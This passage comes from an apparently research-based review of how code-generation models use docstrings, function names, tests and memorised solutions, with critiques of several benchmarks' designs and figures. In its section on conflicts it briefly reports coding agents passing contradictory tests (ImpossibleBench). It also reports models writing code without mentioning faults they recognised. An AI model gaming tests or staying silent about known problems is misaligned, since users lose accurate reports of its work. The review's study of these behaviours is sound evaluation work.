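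GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B lost even more on MBPP, 43 to 44 points. Richter and Papadakis attribute the smaller losses on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench to the worked examples in those benchmarks' prompts. This redundancy probably explains much of the difference, but the edits also differed. The MBPP versions could omit more than one requirement, which may leave too little information in a one-sentence description.

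*When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which removing one word causes a failure. An MBPP task asks for the volume of a triangular prism. Without "triangular", a model wrote a function that takes the area of the base as an input, so it no longer fits tests that supply the triangle's measurements. A programmer could easily have made the same choice, so the model did not misread the prompt. The failure is also evidence against memorisation, because a model that had recalled the stored solution would have passed.

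The second explanation, weak tests, is also realistic. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for coding agents, describes tasks on which every solution examined passed the official tests but failed a new test of a requirement the prompt had not stated. The reference solution passed the new test.

A model's consistency doesn't show that it worked out the missing fact either. On 66.1% of the incomplete MBPP tasks, ten programs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 all behaved the same way in tests, even at a temperature of 0.8. Often all ten were wrong. One original MBPP task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude repeatedly returned the largest number, while the tests required the largest integer. If the tests had required the largest number, the same programs would have passed, and Claude would have seemed to have read the task carefully.

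Memorization is the hardest explanation to rule out, because a recalled solution may not look like a copy. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) gives examples of a model reproducing the logic of a training function with little overlap in the text.

Without these checks, the 86.6% shows only that GPT-5-mini could usually solve HumanEval problems without one stated constraint. The 17 problems it newly failed are more informative because they suggest it had been using the docstring for them.

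### Docstrings complete enough to rebuild a function

Adding information avoids some of these problems. If a fuller docstring leads to a more accurate program and nothing else in the prompt changes, the extra detail must have had an effect.

*Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (Eghbali, Liu and Pradel, 2026) sets a demanding standard for completeness. It calls a docstring "equivalent" to a function if a given model can regenerate the function from the docstring and the surrounding code. Whether a docstring is complete by this standard depends on the model and the surrounding code as well as the text.

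Their tool, Documentary, tries to write such docstrings in a loop:

1. A model writes the function's body from the current docstring and the rest of the file.
2. The same model compares this body with the real one and describes any differences.
3. If they differ, it revises the docstring to cover what was missing or wrong.
4. The process repeats up to five times, and the docstring may be no longer than the function.

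One function in the data, `soft_br`, had only the docstring "Soft breaks". Given that docstring and a file of more than 1,000 lines, the model wrote code that printed a new line. The real function signals a paragraph break and changes a setting called `br_toggle`. After one revision, the docstring mentioned both steps, and the model reproduced the function.

The researchers compared Documentary's docstrings with ones that the same model, GPT-4.1-nano, wrote in a single step. They used 238 functions from 12 Python projects and checked the rebuilt code with each project's own tests. In a second experiment, the model saw only a signature, a docstring and a test with one value missing, and had to predict that value.

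| Docstring | Functions rebuilt | Missing values predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The developers' own | Not compared | 58.3% |
| Written in one step | 34.0% | 70.2% |
| Refined by Documentary | 53.4% | 74.2% |

Both sets of rebuilding prompts contained the rest of the file, so the gain of 19 points must come from the docstrings. The file may still have supplied much of what the model needed, and a run with no docstring would show how much. The prediction experiment avoids this problem because the model couldn't see the file or the function's body. Its gain over the one-step docstrings is smaller, at 19 more correct values out of 480. The larger gain over the developers' docstrings may partly reflect functions that had no docstring, since fewer than half of the 238 functions in the first experiment were documented.

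A single detail in the docstring could change the model's prediction. One function reads a list of permitted web addresses from a setting and returns an empty tuple, written `()` in Python, if the setting is missing. The function's name doesn't indicate whether it returns a tuple or a list. Documentary's docstring included the words "empty tuple", and the model predicted `()`. With either of the other docstrings, it predicted an empty list.

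The benefit also carried over to other models. GPT-5-nano rebuilt 89.6% of the functions from docstrings that Documentary had marked complete, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rebuilt 74.7%. GPT-4.1-nano's own rate is less clear because Eghbali and colleagues report 66.4% in their main results but 88.9% in this comparison. Docstrings limited to the length of the function worked best, and the researchers suspect that longer limits encouraged unnecessary detail that confused the model.

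These results show that models can use detail, at least when it is close to a step-by-step account of the code. They also suggest that removal tests would be better if the tester first wrote a docstring from which the model reliably rebuilds the function under a neutral name and without examples. Deleting one fact from that docstring would then remove the fact from the whole prompt, and the tester could check whether the program changes only where it should. Documentation this complete is rare in practice. In *ReCUBE*, only 10.9% of the files have detailed docstrings that cover inputs, return values and examples, so testers who work with real code will usually have to write the complete docstring themselves.

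## Setting the docstring against the function name or nearby code

A cue-conflict test, in which a function's name and its docstring call for different programs, can show which one a model follows. Removing the name or part of the docstring shows only how much the model's performance drops without it.

### A sum called `product_plus_2`

Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, ran an early test of this kind on Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time. They took the idea from psychology. People who face a hard question sometimes answer an easier, related one instead, and Jones and Steinhardt suspected that Codex might take a similar shortcut by working from the function's name. One of their prompts looked like this:

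```python
def product_plus_2(x, y):
    #returns the sum of its inputs
```

The correct program returns `x + y`. A tester can tell the likely outputs apart by running each one on 3 and 4:

| Output | Result for 3 and 4 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| `return x + y` | 7 | Followed the description |
| `return x * y + 2` | 14 | Followed the name |
| `return x + y + 2` | 9 | Mixed the two |
| `return x * y` | 12 | Took only the operation from the name |

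Inputs of 2 and 2 would be a poor test because both programs that add 2 would return 6, so a mixture would look like a program that followed the name.

Jones and Steinhardt sorted outputs into three categories: correct, matching the function name, and other error. Mixtures of the first two presumably counted as other errors. They made 90 prompts by combining requests for a sum, difference or product with names such as `difference_plus_100`, and put the name in three different places.

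| Position of the name | Correct | Followed the name | Other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No name | 100% | | 0% |
| In the request, after the word "called" | 4.4% | 80.0% | 15.6% |
| In a signature below the request | 4.4% | 70.0% | 25.6% |
| In a signature above the description | 4.6% | 51.7% | 43.7% |

The 100% is by design, because the experiment started from requests that Codex could already solve. It shows that Codex could use the description when no name conflicted with it. By reversing the usual order of two operations, the same paper found that Codex also tends to fall back on familiar programs. But familiarity can't explain the function-name result, because a plain sum is much more common than a product plus 2.

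When the name came above the description, Codex followed the name less often, but its accuracy almost never improved. Instead, it made more errors of other kinds. If many of these were mixtures such as `x + y + 2`, the 4.6% figure understates the description's influence, but the paper doesn't break them down.

The 90 prompts probably include some weak conflicts. The function names used three operations and ten numbers (0 to 5, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000). With three requests, that makes 90 prompts only if every request was paired with every name, including names with the same operation, such as a sum called `sum_plus_5`. Three prompts, including a sum called `sum_plus_0`, would then contain no conflict. The percentages in the table's last row fit 87 prompts, perhaps because Jones and Steinhardt left those three out. In the two rows above, 4.4% is only four prompts, so most of the correct answers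 may have come from prompts without a real conflict.

All the prompts are also close variants of three very simple tasks. The results show that a name could override a clear description, but the 80% figure does not measure how often this happens in ordinary code.

OpenAI saw an earlier sign of the same tendency in 2021, in a version of Codex trained to write docstrings for finished functions. When its researchers graded the docstrings by hand, one of the most common faults was that the model relied too heavily on the function's name and described a problem unrelated to the code.

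### Unrelated or faulty code before the function

Nearby code can compete with a docstring even if it is unrelated to the task. Jones and Steinhardt put an irrelevant function before each HumanEval prompt. The function had the signature and docstring of another, randomly chosen HumanEval problem, and one line of code that didn't solve that problem. The table shows the results for Codex and the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen-mono.

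| Line in the irrelevant function | Codex pass@1 | Codex copied the line | CodeGen pass@1 | CodeGen copied the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No irrelevant function | 32.9% | | 25.6% | |
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 2.4% | 91.7% | 1.5% | 79.3% |
| `pass` | 3.0% | 92.7% | 2.1% | 78.7% |
| `assert False` | 3.3% | 92.7% | 4.2% | 72.6% |
| `return False` | 4.9% | 65.6% | 3.6% | 64.6% |
| `print("Hello world!")` | 10.6% | 62.2% | 11.0% | 58.2% |

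Without the irrelevant function, these lines appeared in only 4.5% of Codex's answers on average, so the models were clearly copying. The experiment has no control in which a correctly finished function comes first, so it doesn't show whether any extra function lowers the score or only an unfinished one.

They also tried a preceding function that was nearly right. It began with the first lines of a correct solution, then went wrong with a loop that only printed the inputs. After it came the real prompt and the same correct lines for Codex to continue. Given one correct line, Codex solved 29.9% of problems with the faulty function and 47.2% without it. Given seven, it solved 40.0% with the faulty function and 70.9% without it. Given none, the faulty function did no harm (34.1% with it, 32.9% without).

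When the prompt included at least one correct line, 32% to 61% of the answers contained the start of the faulty loop. Many of these answers copied only part of the faulty code, so Codex was combining it with its own. Giving the two functions different names hardly changed the results, which rules out the shared name as the cause.

Newer models still copy code that doesn't fit. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested models on adapting reused code to a new setting, and in nearly 60% of cases they overlooked a mismatch and carried it over. In a Snake game, for example, Kimi-K2 copied code that only moved the snake, although the program already had a method that also updated the snake's length and the score. But adapting code requires a model to keep most of what it receives, so this result is weaker evidence about docstrings than the HumanEval experiments.

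### Are names the better guide?

Codex learned to predict code from GitHub, and Jones and Steinhardt acknowledge that programs there may match their function signatures more often than their docstrings. If so, `x * y + 2` is a good prediction for the body of a function named `product_plus_2`. Similarly, a file whose first function contains only `pass` probably has other unfinished functions. On this view, Codex was matching its training data, and the experiments don't show that it failed to read the docstring.

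Jones and Steinhardt reply that their tests expose errors whichever behaviour counts as correct. If Codex should follow the name, it still failed to do so on 20% to 48% of the prompts. This fairly answers anyone who thinks Codex had a consistent and sensible rule. But it doesn't explain why Codex gave the name so much weight, and the objection may well be right about that.

A model that writes a product when the docstring asks for a sum may have ignored the docstring, or it may have read it and still followed the function name. The difference matters little to a user who wanted a sum, but it affects what a tester can conclude. A tester can separate these possibilities by adding a sentence such as "The description is correct and the function name is out of date." If the model then writes the sum, it had been weighing the two sources. If it still writes the product, it is also failing to use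 an explicit instruction.

### Newer models and misleading names

No published study seems to have repeated the name-against-docstring test on recent instruction-trained or reasoning models, with separate scores for programs that follow the function name and programs that follow the docstring. The closest studies each measure something slightly different.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, changed key words in 50 LeetCode problems, for example from "max" to "min", and either kept the original function name or replaced it with `solved`. They removed the worked examples so that these couldn't contradict the new wording. They ran the models' programs on the original tests, where a pass means the model had solved the old problem. The median pass rate was 46% with the original name and 34% without it, which suggests that models sometimes followed the old name over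 the new wording.

Part of that gap may arise because models find a task harder without a descriptive name, since hiding the name also lowered the pass rate when the researchers deleted words instead of reversing them. The new tasks had no tests, so a failure could mean that the model followed the change or that it wrote bad code. With the name hidden, the three reasoning models reverted to the old solution about as often as the standard models did. The researchers didn't test them with the name visible, so these results don't show how they respond to a misleading name.

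*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested four instruction-trained models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, on completing HumanEval functions with misleading names taken from unrelated code. Performance generally fell. But the prompts left out the problem description, so the names conflicted only with the partial code.

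Other studies use misleading names in finished code. *When Names Disappear* asks models to predict the output of functions such as one that computes a sum but is named `compute_max`. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) found that reasoning models made confident errors more often when names were misleading. Names can therefore still mislead newer models, but it remains unknown how often they would override a clear docstring.

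### Descriptions against tests

*When Specifications Conflict* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the most carefully controlled recent conflict test in code generation, keeps function names out of the conflict. It uses 67 pairs of tasks built from MBPP. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as whether matching is case-sensitive or whether ties go to the first or last item. Each prompt combines a description of one task with three visible tests for the other. If the original function name would reveal the disputed detail, both tasks get a neutral name.

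Every pair produces four prompts, because the researchers swap which task the description covers and whether the description or the tests come first. One task in each pair is the original MBPP problem, which a model may have memorised. That problem appears in the description as often as in the tests, so memorisation can't favour either source overall. The researchers then use hidden tests to determine which task the program solves. They separately count programs that pass the visible tests but fail the hidden tests for both tasks.

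The table gives results for seven of the 12 models, counting only programs that clearly followed one source.

| Model | Followed the tests | Followed the description |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 94.0% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 69.3% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 17.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16.5% | 83.5% |

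Claude may have used both the description and the tests, found that they disagreed and chosen the tests. A test states an exact result, and many programmers would trust it over a sentence. Gemma may have followed the description because it couldn't work out the rule from three tests. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily mean that Claude reads descriptions less well than Gemma. Giving each model the tests without a description would help to check these explanations.

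The preference also depends on the form of the information. In a separate set of mathematical tasks, Wang, Zhou and colleagues gave models plain English that conflicted with worked examples, and the models followed the English in 77.8% of the answers that matched either source. A result for conflicts between descriptions and tests therefore may not hold for conflicts between descriptions and names.

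### Contradictions inside the description

A description can also contradict itself. Larbi and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite HumanEval and MBPP tasks to make them incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Five researchers reviewed the rewritten tasks, and the team corrected those that failed. The table shows pass@1 for three of the seven models and the average for all seven.

| Model and benchmark | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
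|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, HumanEval | 73.8% | 45.1% | 34.8% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HumanEval | 86.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 8.5% |
| CodeLlama-34B, HumanEval | 50.0% | 29.3% | 26.8% | 4.9% |
| All seven, HumanEval | 67.7% | 45.5% | 40.4% | 6.6% |
| All seven, MBPP | 42.1% | 24.3% | 25.6% | 17.0% |

Contradictory HumanEval descriptions lowered the scores of six of the seven models by at least 45 points, though the paper summarises the drop as 20 to 40 points.

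We can't conclude from these scores that the models' ability collapsed, because the researchers ran every program on the original tests, so a model that obeyed the inserted clause also failed. One altered task is to find the first duplicate in an array but "return last one". A program that returns the last duplicate follows part of the prompt and still scores zero.

Some of the "contradictory" tasks are consistent. The original `flip_case` problem swaps capitals and small letters. The altered version capitalises the small letters and leaves existing capitals alone, which is a different task. A model that followed the altered version would fail the original tests, while one that recalled the old solution would pass. Near-zero scores may therefore partly reflect models using the new text. Where the altered text has a coherent meaning, a second set of tests for that meaning would show how often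 models followed it.

Several of the printed ambiguous versions of HumanEval problems have lost their signature and worked examples as well as their precise wording. Some of the 27-point average loss could come from the missing signatures and examples rather than from the ambiguity.

### Whether models notice a faulty prompt

Larbi and colleagues also asked the models to sort 300 original and 300 altered descriptions into clear and unclear. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The models scored between −0.1 and 0.47. Most recognised contradictions better than ambiguity, but when asked to explain what was wrong, they usually gave irrelevant or unclear answers.

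Noticing a fault without being asked is harder. *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 1,800 prompts with deliberate faults, some made by deleting information and others by inserting misleading comments or hints. Each prompt came in two versions, one with an instruction to check for errors and one without.

| Model | Reported the fault unasked | Unasked, misleading insertions only | Reported it when told to check |
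|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57% | 59% | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 29% | 81% |
| Llama-3-70B | 16% | 16% | 46% |
| o3-mini | 16% | 14% | 68% |
| o4-mini | 12% | 16% | 71% |

GPT-4.1 could recognise most of the faults but usually wrote code without mentioning them. Training a model to reason before it answers doesn't reliably fix this. DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and o4-mini are all reasoning models, and they include both the best and the worst scores for mentioning faults without being asked.

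The scores in the last column may be too generous. Li and colleagues didn't give the models the original, sound prompts with the same instruction to check, so they didn't measure false alarms. A model told to look for errors may report one even when there is none. A model that reports nothing hasn't always failed, because it can sometimes fill in a deleted detail correctly from the rest of the prompt.

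### What a model should do about a conflict

When a docstring disagrees with a function's name, following the docstring is usually sensible. A docstring has room for exact rules and exceptions, while a name has to be short. Programmers may also be unable to change the name because other code calls the function by it. But docstrings can be wrong too. If a function called `max_value` has the docstring "Return the smallest value", a programmer probably copied the text from `min_value` and forgot to change it, so the name is the better guide.

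Researchers who study such conflicts don't recommend always trusting the same source. Wang, Zhou and colleagues point out that tests can be incomplete, out of date or wrong, and argue that models should use the context to decide what to trust. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, similarly hold that when names or comments in finished code disagree with the code itself, neither is authoritative without outside evidence.

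Asking the user is safest when a wrong guess would be expensive, as with a function that transfers money. For a small function, answering a question may take the user longer than correcting a wrong guess, so a reasonable default is to write what the docstring describes and point out the mismatch. A chat model can mention the mismatch in its reply, and a completion tool can note it in a code comment.

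Models may need an explicit option to do either. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues allowed "uncertain" as an answer to their mathematical conflicts, DeepSeek-V4 chose it in about 6% of trials and GPT-5-nano in about 17%. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found that giving coding agents an option to stop and flag the problem cut GPT-5's rate of passing contradictory tests from 54% to 9%.

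When a model follows the function name over the docstring, mentioning the conflict gives the user a chance to correct it. Testers who count these warnings also need to run the same prompts with matching names and docstrings to measure false alarms. If a model warns about 90% of the conflicts but also about 60% of the matching prompts, programmers will soon ignore its warnings.

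## Changing the task while keeping it close to a familiar one

In an altered-task test, the tester takes a problem the model has probably seen many times and edits a few words so that a different program is correct. The tester then makes the rest of the prompt agree with the edit, so that only what the model learned in training still favours the old program. In a cue-conflict test, parts of the prompt contradict each other, so going against the docstring may be reasonable.

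### One edited word

Here is an invented example of a familiar exercise:

```python
def pick_word(text: str) -> str:
    """Return the longest word in text. If there is a tie, return the first."""
```

The usual solution is `return max(text.split(), key=len)`. If the tester replaces "longest" with "shortest", the correct program needs `min` instead of `max`.

| Text | Old program returns | New task requires |
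|---|---|---|
| "a small red boat" | "small" | "a" |
| "to be or not" | "not" | "to" |

The old solution fails on both texts. As in a cue-conflict test, the tester needs one set of tests for the old meaning and another for the new. A program that passes the old tests but fails the new ones is the old solution.

As in the relocation test, the function has a neutral name and the prompt has no examples. The edit has to be small because heavier rewriting may itself stop a model from recalling a solution. Akli and colleagues suspect that new variable names did this in some of their tasks.

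New tests are easy to make. The tester keeps the old inputs, updates the reference solution to match the changed task, and runs it to get the new expected outputs. *From Laboratory to Real-World Applications* (2026), which alters code from real repositories, rebuilds its tests this way. It discards any altered test that doesn't run, fails its new assertions, or no longer makes the same sequence of library calls.

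### Why a pass depends on the text

A model can pass a rewording or removal test without using the docstring. The `pick_word` example tests reading more directly because the edited word is the only thing in the prompt that distinguishes the two tasks. A model that reliably writes `max` for "longest" and `min` for "shortest" must be using that word.

Failures need more careful interpretation, because a model that returns the old program may have taken the changed text into account and then overridden it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes reasoning models such as Qwen3-32B and o3 falling back on the familiar solution when maths problems and logic puzzles were altered. When a prompt stated outright that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway.

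### Early tests on Codex

Jones and Steinhardt ran a small version of this test in 2022. Programmers often square two numbers and then add them, as when calculating a distance, and the researchers assumed that adding first and then squaring the total is rarer. They combined three operations on two numbers (sum, difference and product) with four on a single number (square, cube, quadruple and square root), and asked Codex for each combination in both orders. These prompts contained no contradiction, unlike the ones they wrote with conflicting names.

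Codex's accuracy fell from 50% to 17% when the operations were in the less usual order. In 75% of the cases where the reversal led to an error, Codex wrote the program for the more common order. For example, when asked for a function that squares the sum of its inputs, Codex correctly named it `square_sum` but returned the sum of the squares.

There are only 12 combinations, so the fall is from six correct programs to two, and the 75% is consistent with three answers out of four. If four problems broke and none improved, McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.125. In five of the combinations, the order of operations makes no difference. Quadrupling a sum gives the same result as adding the quadrupled numbers, and squaring a product gives the same result as multiplying the squares, so these prompts can't show whether a model has returned to the old program.

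The direction of the errors is better evidence. When Jones and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with the description below the signature, 27% of the errors (consistent with three out of 11) replaced the rarer order of operations with the common one, and none did the reverse. Difficulty probably doesn't explain this, because `(x + y) ** 2` is no harder to write than `x ** 2 + y ** 2`.

*DS-1000* (Lai, Li and colleagues, 2022) added a control for wording. The researchers chose 20 exercises from numpy-100, a collection for Python's NumPy library whose solutions appear thousands of times on GitHub. They rewrote the exercises by hand. Some versions kept the original solution, while others changed it without making the task harder for a person, for example by asking for a minimum instead of a maximum. They tested a later version of Codex.

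| Version of the exercises | Codex pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Original | 72.5% |
| Reworded, same solution | 50.8% |
| Task changed, similar difficulty | 23.6% |

Codex still gave the original answer in 36% of the cases with a changed task. Rewording alone caused 22 points of the 49-point fall. Without the middle row, all 49 points would look like a failure to follow the new task. Even changing "min" to "max" took some work, because the annotators had to find every "smallest" and "minimum" in the problem and update the surrounding code, the reference solution and the scoring.

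### Rewriting benchmarks automatically

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation*, applied the design to the whole of BigCodeBench and of MBPP+, a 378-task version of MBPP with more tests. Their pipeline starts from the solution instead of the description:

1. GPT-5 changes one piece of logic in the reference solution, without adding `if` statements.
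2. It edits the description to match, keeping as much of the original phrasing as it can.
3. In a separate step, GPT-5 judges whether the new description fits the new code and whether the task is about as hard as before.
4. The new solution has to pass the new tests.
5. Four experienced programmers review every pair without seeing any model's results.

One MBPP+ task is to convert a number to binary. The altered version reverses the digits, so 8 gives "0001" instead of "1000".

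Working from the code guarantees that the new task has a solution. But GPT-5 could rename the function if the old name would mislead, and `decimal_to_binary` became `decimal_to_binary_rev`. The published prompt also includes the result for 8. A model could pick up the change from the new name or from that result, so a pass is weaker evidence that it read the prose than a pass on `pick_word` would be.

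### Harmful recall and ordinary reuse

Correct programs share library calls and standard patterns, so similar code is not a fault in itself. Zhang and colleagues consider recall harmful only when a model still produces the old solution after the task has changed. Their Harmful Memorization Index multiplies a measure of similarity by a measure of failure.

For each altered task i, they compare the model's program with the *original* reference solution:

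S_i = (AST_i + Edit_i) / 2

AST_i measures how far the two programs share a structure, and Edit_i how few changes would turn one text into the other. Both run from 0 to 1. Sim is the average of S_i over all the altered tasks. The second quantity is the relative drop in accuracy:

RAD = max(0, 1 − accuracy on altered tasks / accuracy on original tasks)

The index is HMI = Sim × RAD. On BigCodeBench, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct solved 38.0% of the original tasks and 19.6% of the altered ones, a relative drop (RAD) of 0.48. Its similarity (Sim) was about 0.27, which gives an index of 0.13.

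Two other results show what the multiplication does:

| Model and benchmark | Similarity | Relative drop | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick, MBPP+ | 0.267 | 0.031 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BigCodeBench | 0.213 | 0.444 | 0.095 |

Maverick's programs look more like the original solutions, but its accuracy hardly fell, so the resemblance counts as ordinary reuse under the index. The distinction still matters for current models. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of the code sections in a repository benchmark almost word for word, but saw no evidence that memorisation affected the ranking of models. *E2E-SWE* (2026) reports that heavy overlap with the reference code by no means guarantees that an agent solves the task.

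The index multiplies two averages, so the similarity could come from correct programs and the drop from programs that look nothing like the old solution. A second version avoids this by taking only the tasks a model originally solved, giving each one its similarity score if the model fails the altered task and zero otherwise, and averaging the results.

Even this version can mislead. The new solution differs from the old one in a single piece of logic, so a real attempt at the new task with a small bug also resembles the old solution. Comparing text can also miss recalled code. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, a model rebuilt a function that identifies credit-card brands and matched the original on nine of ten inputs, with almost no text in common. An index based on similar text would score such recall near zero. Running the failed programs on the old tests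 deals with both cases, since a program that returns "1000" for 8 has solved the old task however it is written.

Zhang and colleagues use "memorization" only as a name for this behaviour. The index can't show whether a task was in a model's training data.

### Model size and task difficulty

The study covers six sizes each of Qwen-2.5-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-Coder, plus four Llama models. For the Instruct series, it also includes GPT-5's meaning-preserving rewordings of every task. The table gives pass@1 for five of the six sizes.

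| Parameters | MBPP+ original / reworded / altered | BigCodeBench original / reworded / altered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.2 / 41.8 / 29.4% | 9.5 / 9.6 / 3.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 57.7 / 59.5 / 45.5% | 22.8 / 23.6 / 9.6% |
| 7 billion | 68.5 / 69.0 / 62.7% | 38.0 / 34.6 / 19.6% |
| 14 billion | 70.4 / 71.2 / 67.5% | 38.9 / 36.6 / 24.6% |
| 32 billion | 75.1 / 75.9 / 77.2% | 44.0 / 40.7 / 27.0% |

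On MBPP+, the drop in score on altered tasks shrank as models grew, then disappeared. The largest model solved eight more altered tasks than original ones, and its index was zero. On BigCodeBench, the largest model still lost 39% of its score. The index fell from 0.144 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.084 at 14 billion, then rose to 0.114 at 32 billion. Similarity to the old solutions often stayed high or rose as models grew, so similarity alone would have suggested that large models memorise more harmfully.

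The type of edit also mattered. On MBPP+, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 72.1% to 80.9% when the edit reversed the logic, such as changing maximum to minimum. It fell from 64.0% to 48.8% when the edit changed a constraint, such as a bound or the step of a loop. A test that only reversed the logic could therefore miss most of the failures.

The gap on BigCodeBench is harder to interpret because the researchers had to write new tests for it, whereas for MBPP+ they reused the old inputs. If some of the new tests are stricter than the originals, or check details that the new description leaves out, scores on the altered tasks will be too low. Results on the reworded tasks can't show whether this happened, because those tasks kept the original tests.

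### Further training

Zhang and colleagues also trained models on four-fifths of BigCodeBench and tested them on the rest. They used two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained a model to reproduce the reference solutions, and PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, rewarded it whenever its program passed all the tests.

Fine-tuning raised both accuracy and the index. For Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B, accuracy rose from 36.0% at an early checkpoint to 42.5% at a late one, and the index rose from 0.154 to 0.222. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show where such increases come from. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the 228 test tasks.

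| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Original tasks solved | Altered tasks solved | Similarity | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59 | 37 | 0.192 | 0.072 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63 | 35 | 0.409 | 0.182 |
| PPO | 61 | 39 | 0.222 | 0.080 |

The index more than doubled after fine-tuning, but the model solved only two fewer altered tasks. About three-quarters of the increase comes from similarity. The model had learned to write in the style of the reference solutions, as it was trained to do, and the test tasks were not in the training set. The results for fine-tuning and PPO differ by four altered tasks, which is too few to show that either method makes a model read more carefully.

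*Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (2024) made subtle changes to HumanEval tasks. Instruction-tuned models' scores fell by 7.6% on average, compared with less than 1% for base models. The paper suggests that instruction tuning may have overfitted models to HumanEval's exact descriptions.

### Retold tasks and reversed tasks

In *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B rewrite 100 LeetCode problems from LiveCodeBench in seven ways. The paper presents all seven as tests of robust reasoning, but they should be considered separately because a model should keep its solution after some rewrites and change it after others.

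| What happens to the task | Rewrites |
|---|---|
| Retold | As a story, as a game, or in another setting (an array of integers becomes daily revenue) |
| Meant to stay the same, with details changed | Different examples, or an added constraint that is supposed to be irrelevant |
| Altered | The opposite goal (a minimum for a maximum), or a milder change ("non-decreasing" for "increasing") |

Claude-3.7-Sonnet rated from 1 to 10 how well each rewrite preserved the original logic. Story rewrites averaged 8.9, and opposite-goal rewrites averaged 1.8. Rewrites with "irrelevant" constraints averaged only 3.8, so many of these constraints may have changed the task. For example, one stated that the input is a palindrome, and a program that relied on this could fail the original tests.

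The most surprising results are the gains. According to the paper's overall scores, different examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 35 points and Qwen2.5-Coder's by 25, and stories raised them by 26 and 21. Roh and colleagues suggest that terse problem statements may not bring out all that models can do. But for the rewritten prompts, the overall scores don't match the paper's own breakdown by difficulty. In each pair below, the first number is the published overall score and the second is the score the breakdown implies.

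| Model | Original | Story | Different examples | Opposite goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 95% | 97 / 94% | 93 / 85% | 43 / 22% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 90% | 63 / 41% | 63 / 38% | 15 / 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 59% | 80 / 61% | 84 / 68% | 47 / 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19% | 45 / 22% | 54 / 31% | 8 / 1% |

In the breakdown, stories helped only two of the nine models, which each solved two or three more problems. Different examples still helped Llama solve 12 more problems and Qwen nine more, so some of the gains may be real, but the headline figures are not reliable enough to quote.

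Claude's losses on retold tasks are large by either count, and one of them shows a model can understand a description and still write the wrong program. The retelling turned a problem about arrays into one about project tasks, where at least one of every three consecutive tasks had to reach a certain priority. Claude restated this rule correctly, but its code raised every task to that priority, which took 13 steps when three were enough.

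The scores for opposite goals have a worse problem, because the researchers found that many of the tests still checked for the old answers. One original problem counts passengers over 60, and the altered one counts those aged 60 or under. Claude, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-14B wrote `age <= 60` and failed the tests, while Qwen2.5-Coder wrote `age > 60` and passed. The fall in Gemini's score from 95% therefore includes cases in which it followed the new text correctly.

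The tests for the milder changes are also misaligned. On one of these problems, Llama and Gemini both answered 3, but the harness expected 3 from Llama and 0 from Gemini. Llama's published rise from 19% to 29% on these tasks therefore doesn't show that it read them carefully. Roh and colleagues acknowledge the misaligned tests, and their individual cases are still useful. In one, Gemini was asked to minimize a quantity but wrote the familiar program that maximizes it, and the outdated test passed it.

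### When the new task is harder

A model may also fail an altered task because the edit made the task harder. Finding the shortest route between two places on a map is a textbook exercise, but changing "shortest" to "longest" makes it a famously hard problem if the route can't visit any place twice. An edit can also make a task trivial. In one of Roh and colleagues' problems, the program must find the fewest letters that can be left over after cutting a string into dictionary words. In the reversed version it must find the most, and the answer in their example is the length of the whole string, because the program doesn't have to use any words.

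Human raters can spot obvious changes in difficulty. In Zhang and colleagues' study, four programmers judged 91% of the altered MBPP+ tasks to be about as hard as the originals, 4% harder and 5% easier. For BigCodeBench the figures were 79%, 11% and 10%. Since about as many tasks were rated harder as easier, perceived difficulty is unlikely to explain a 39% drop.

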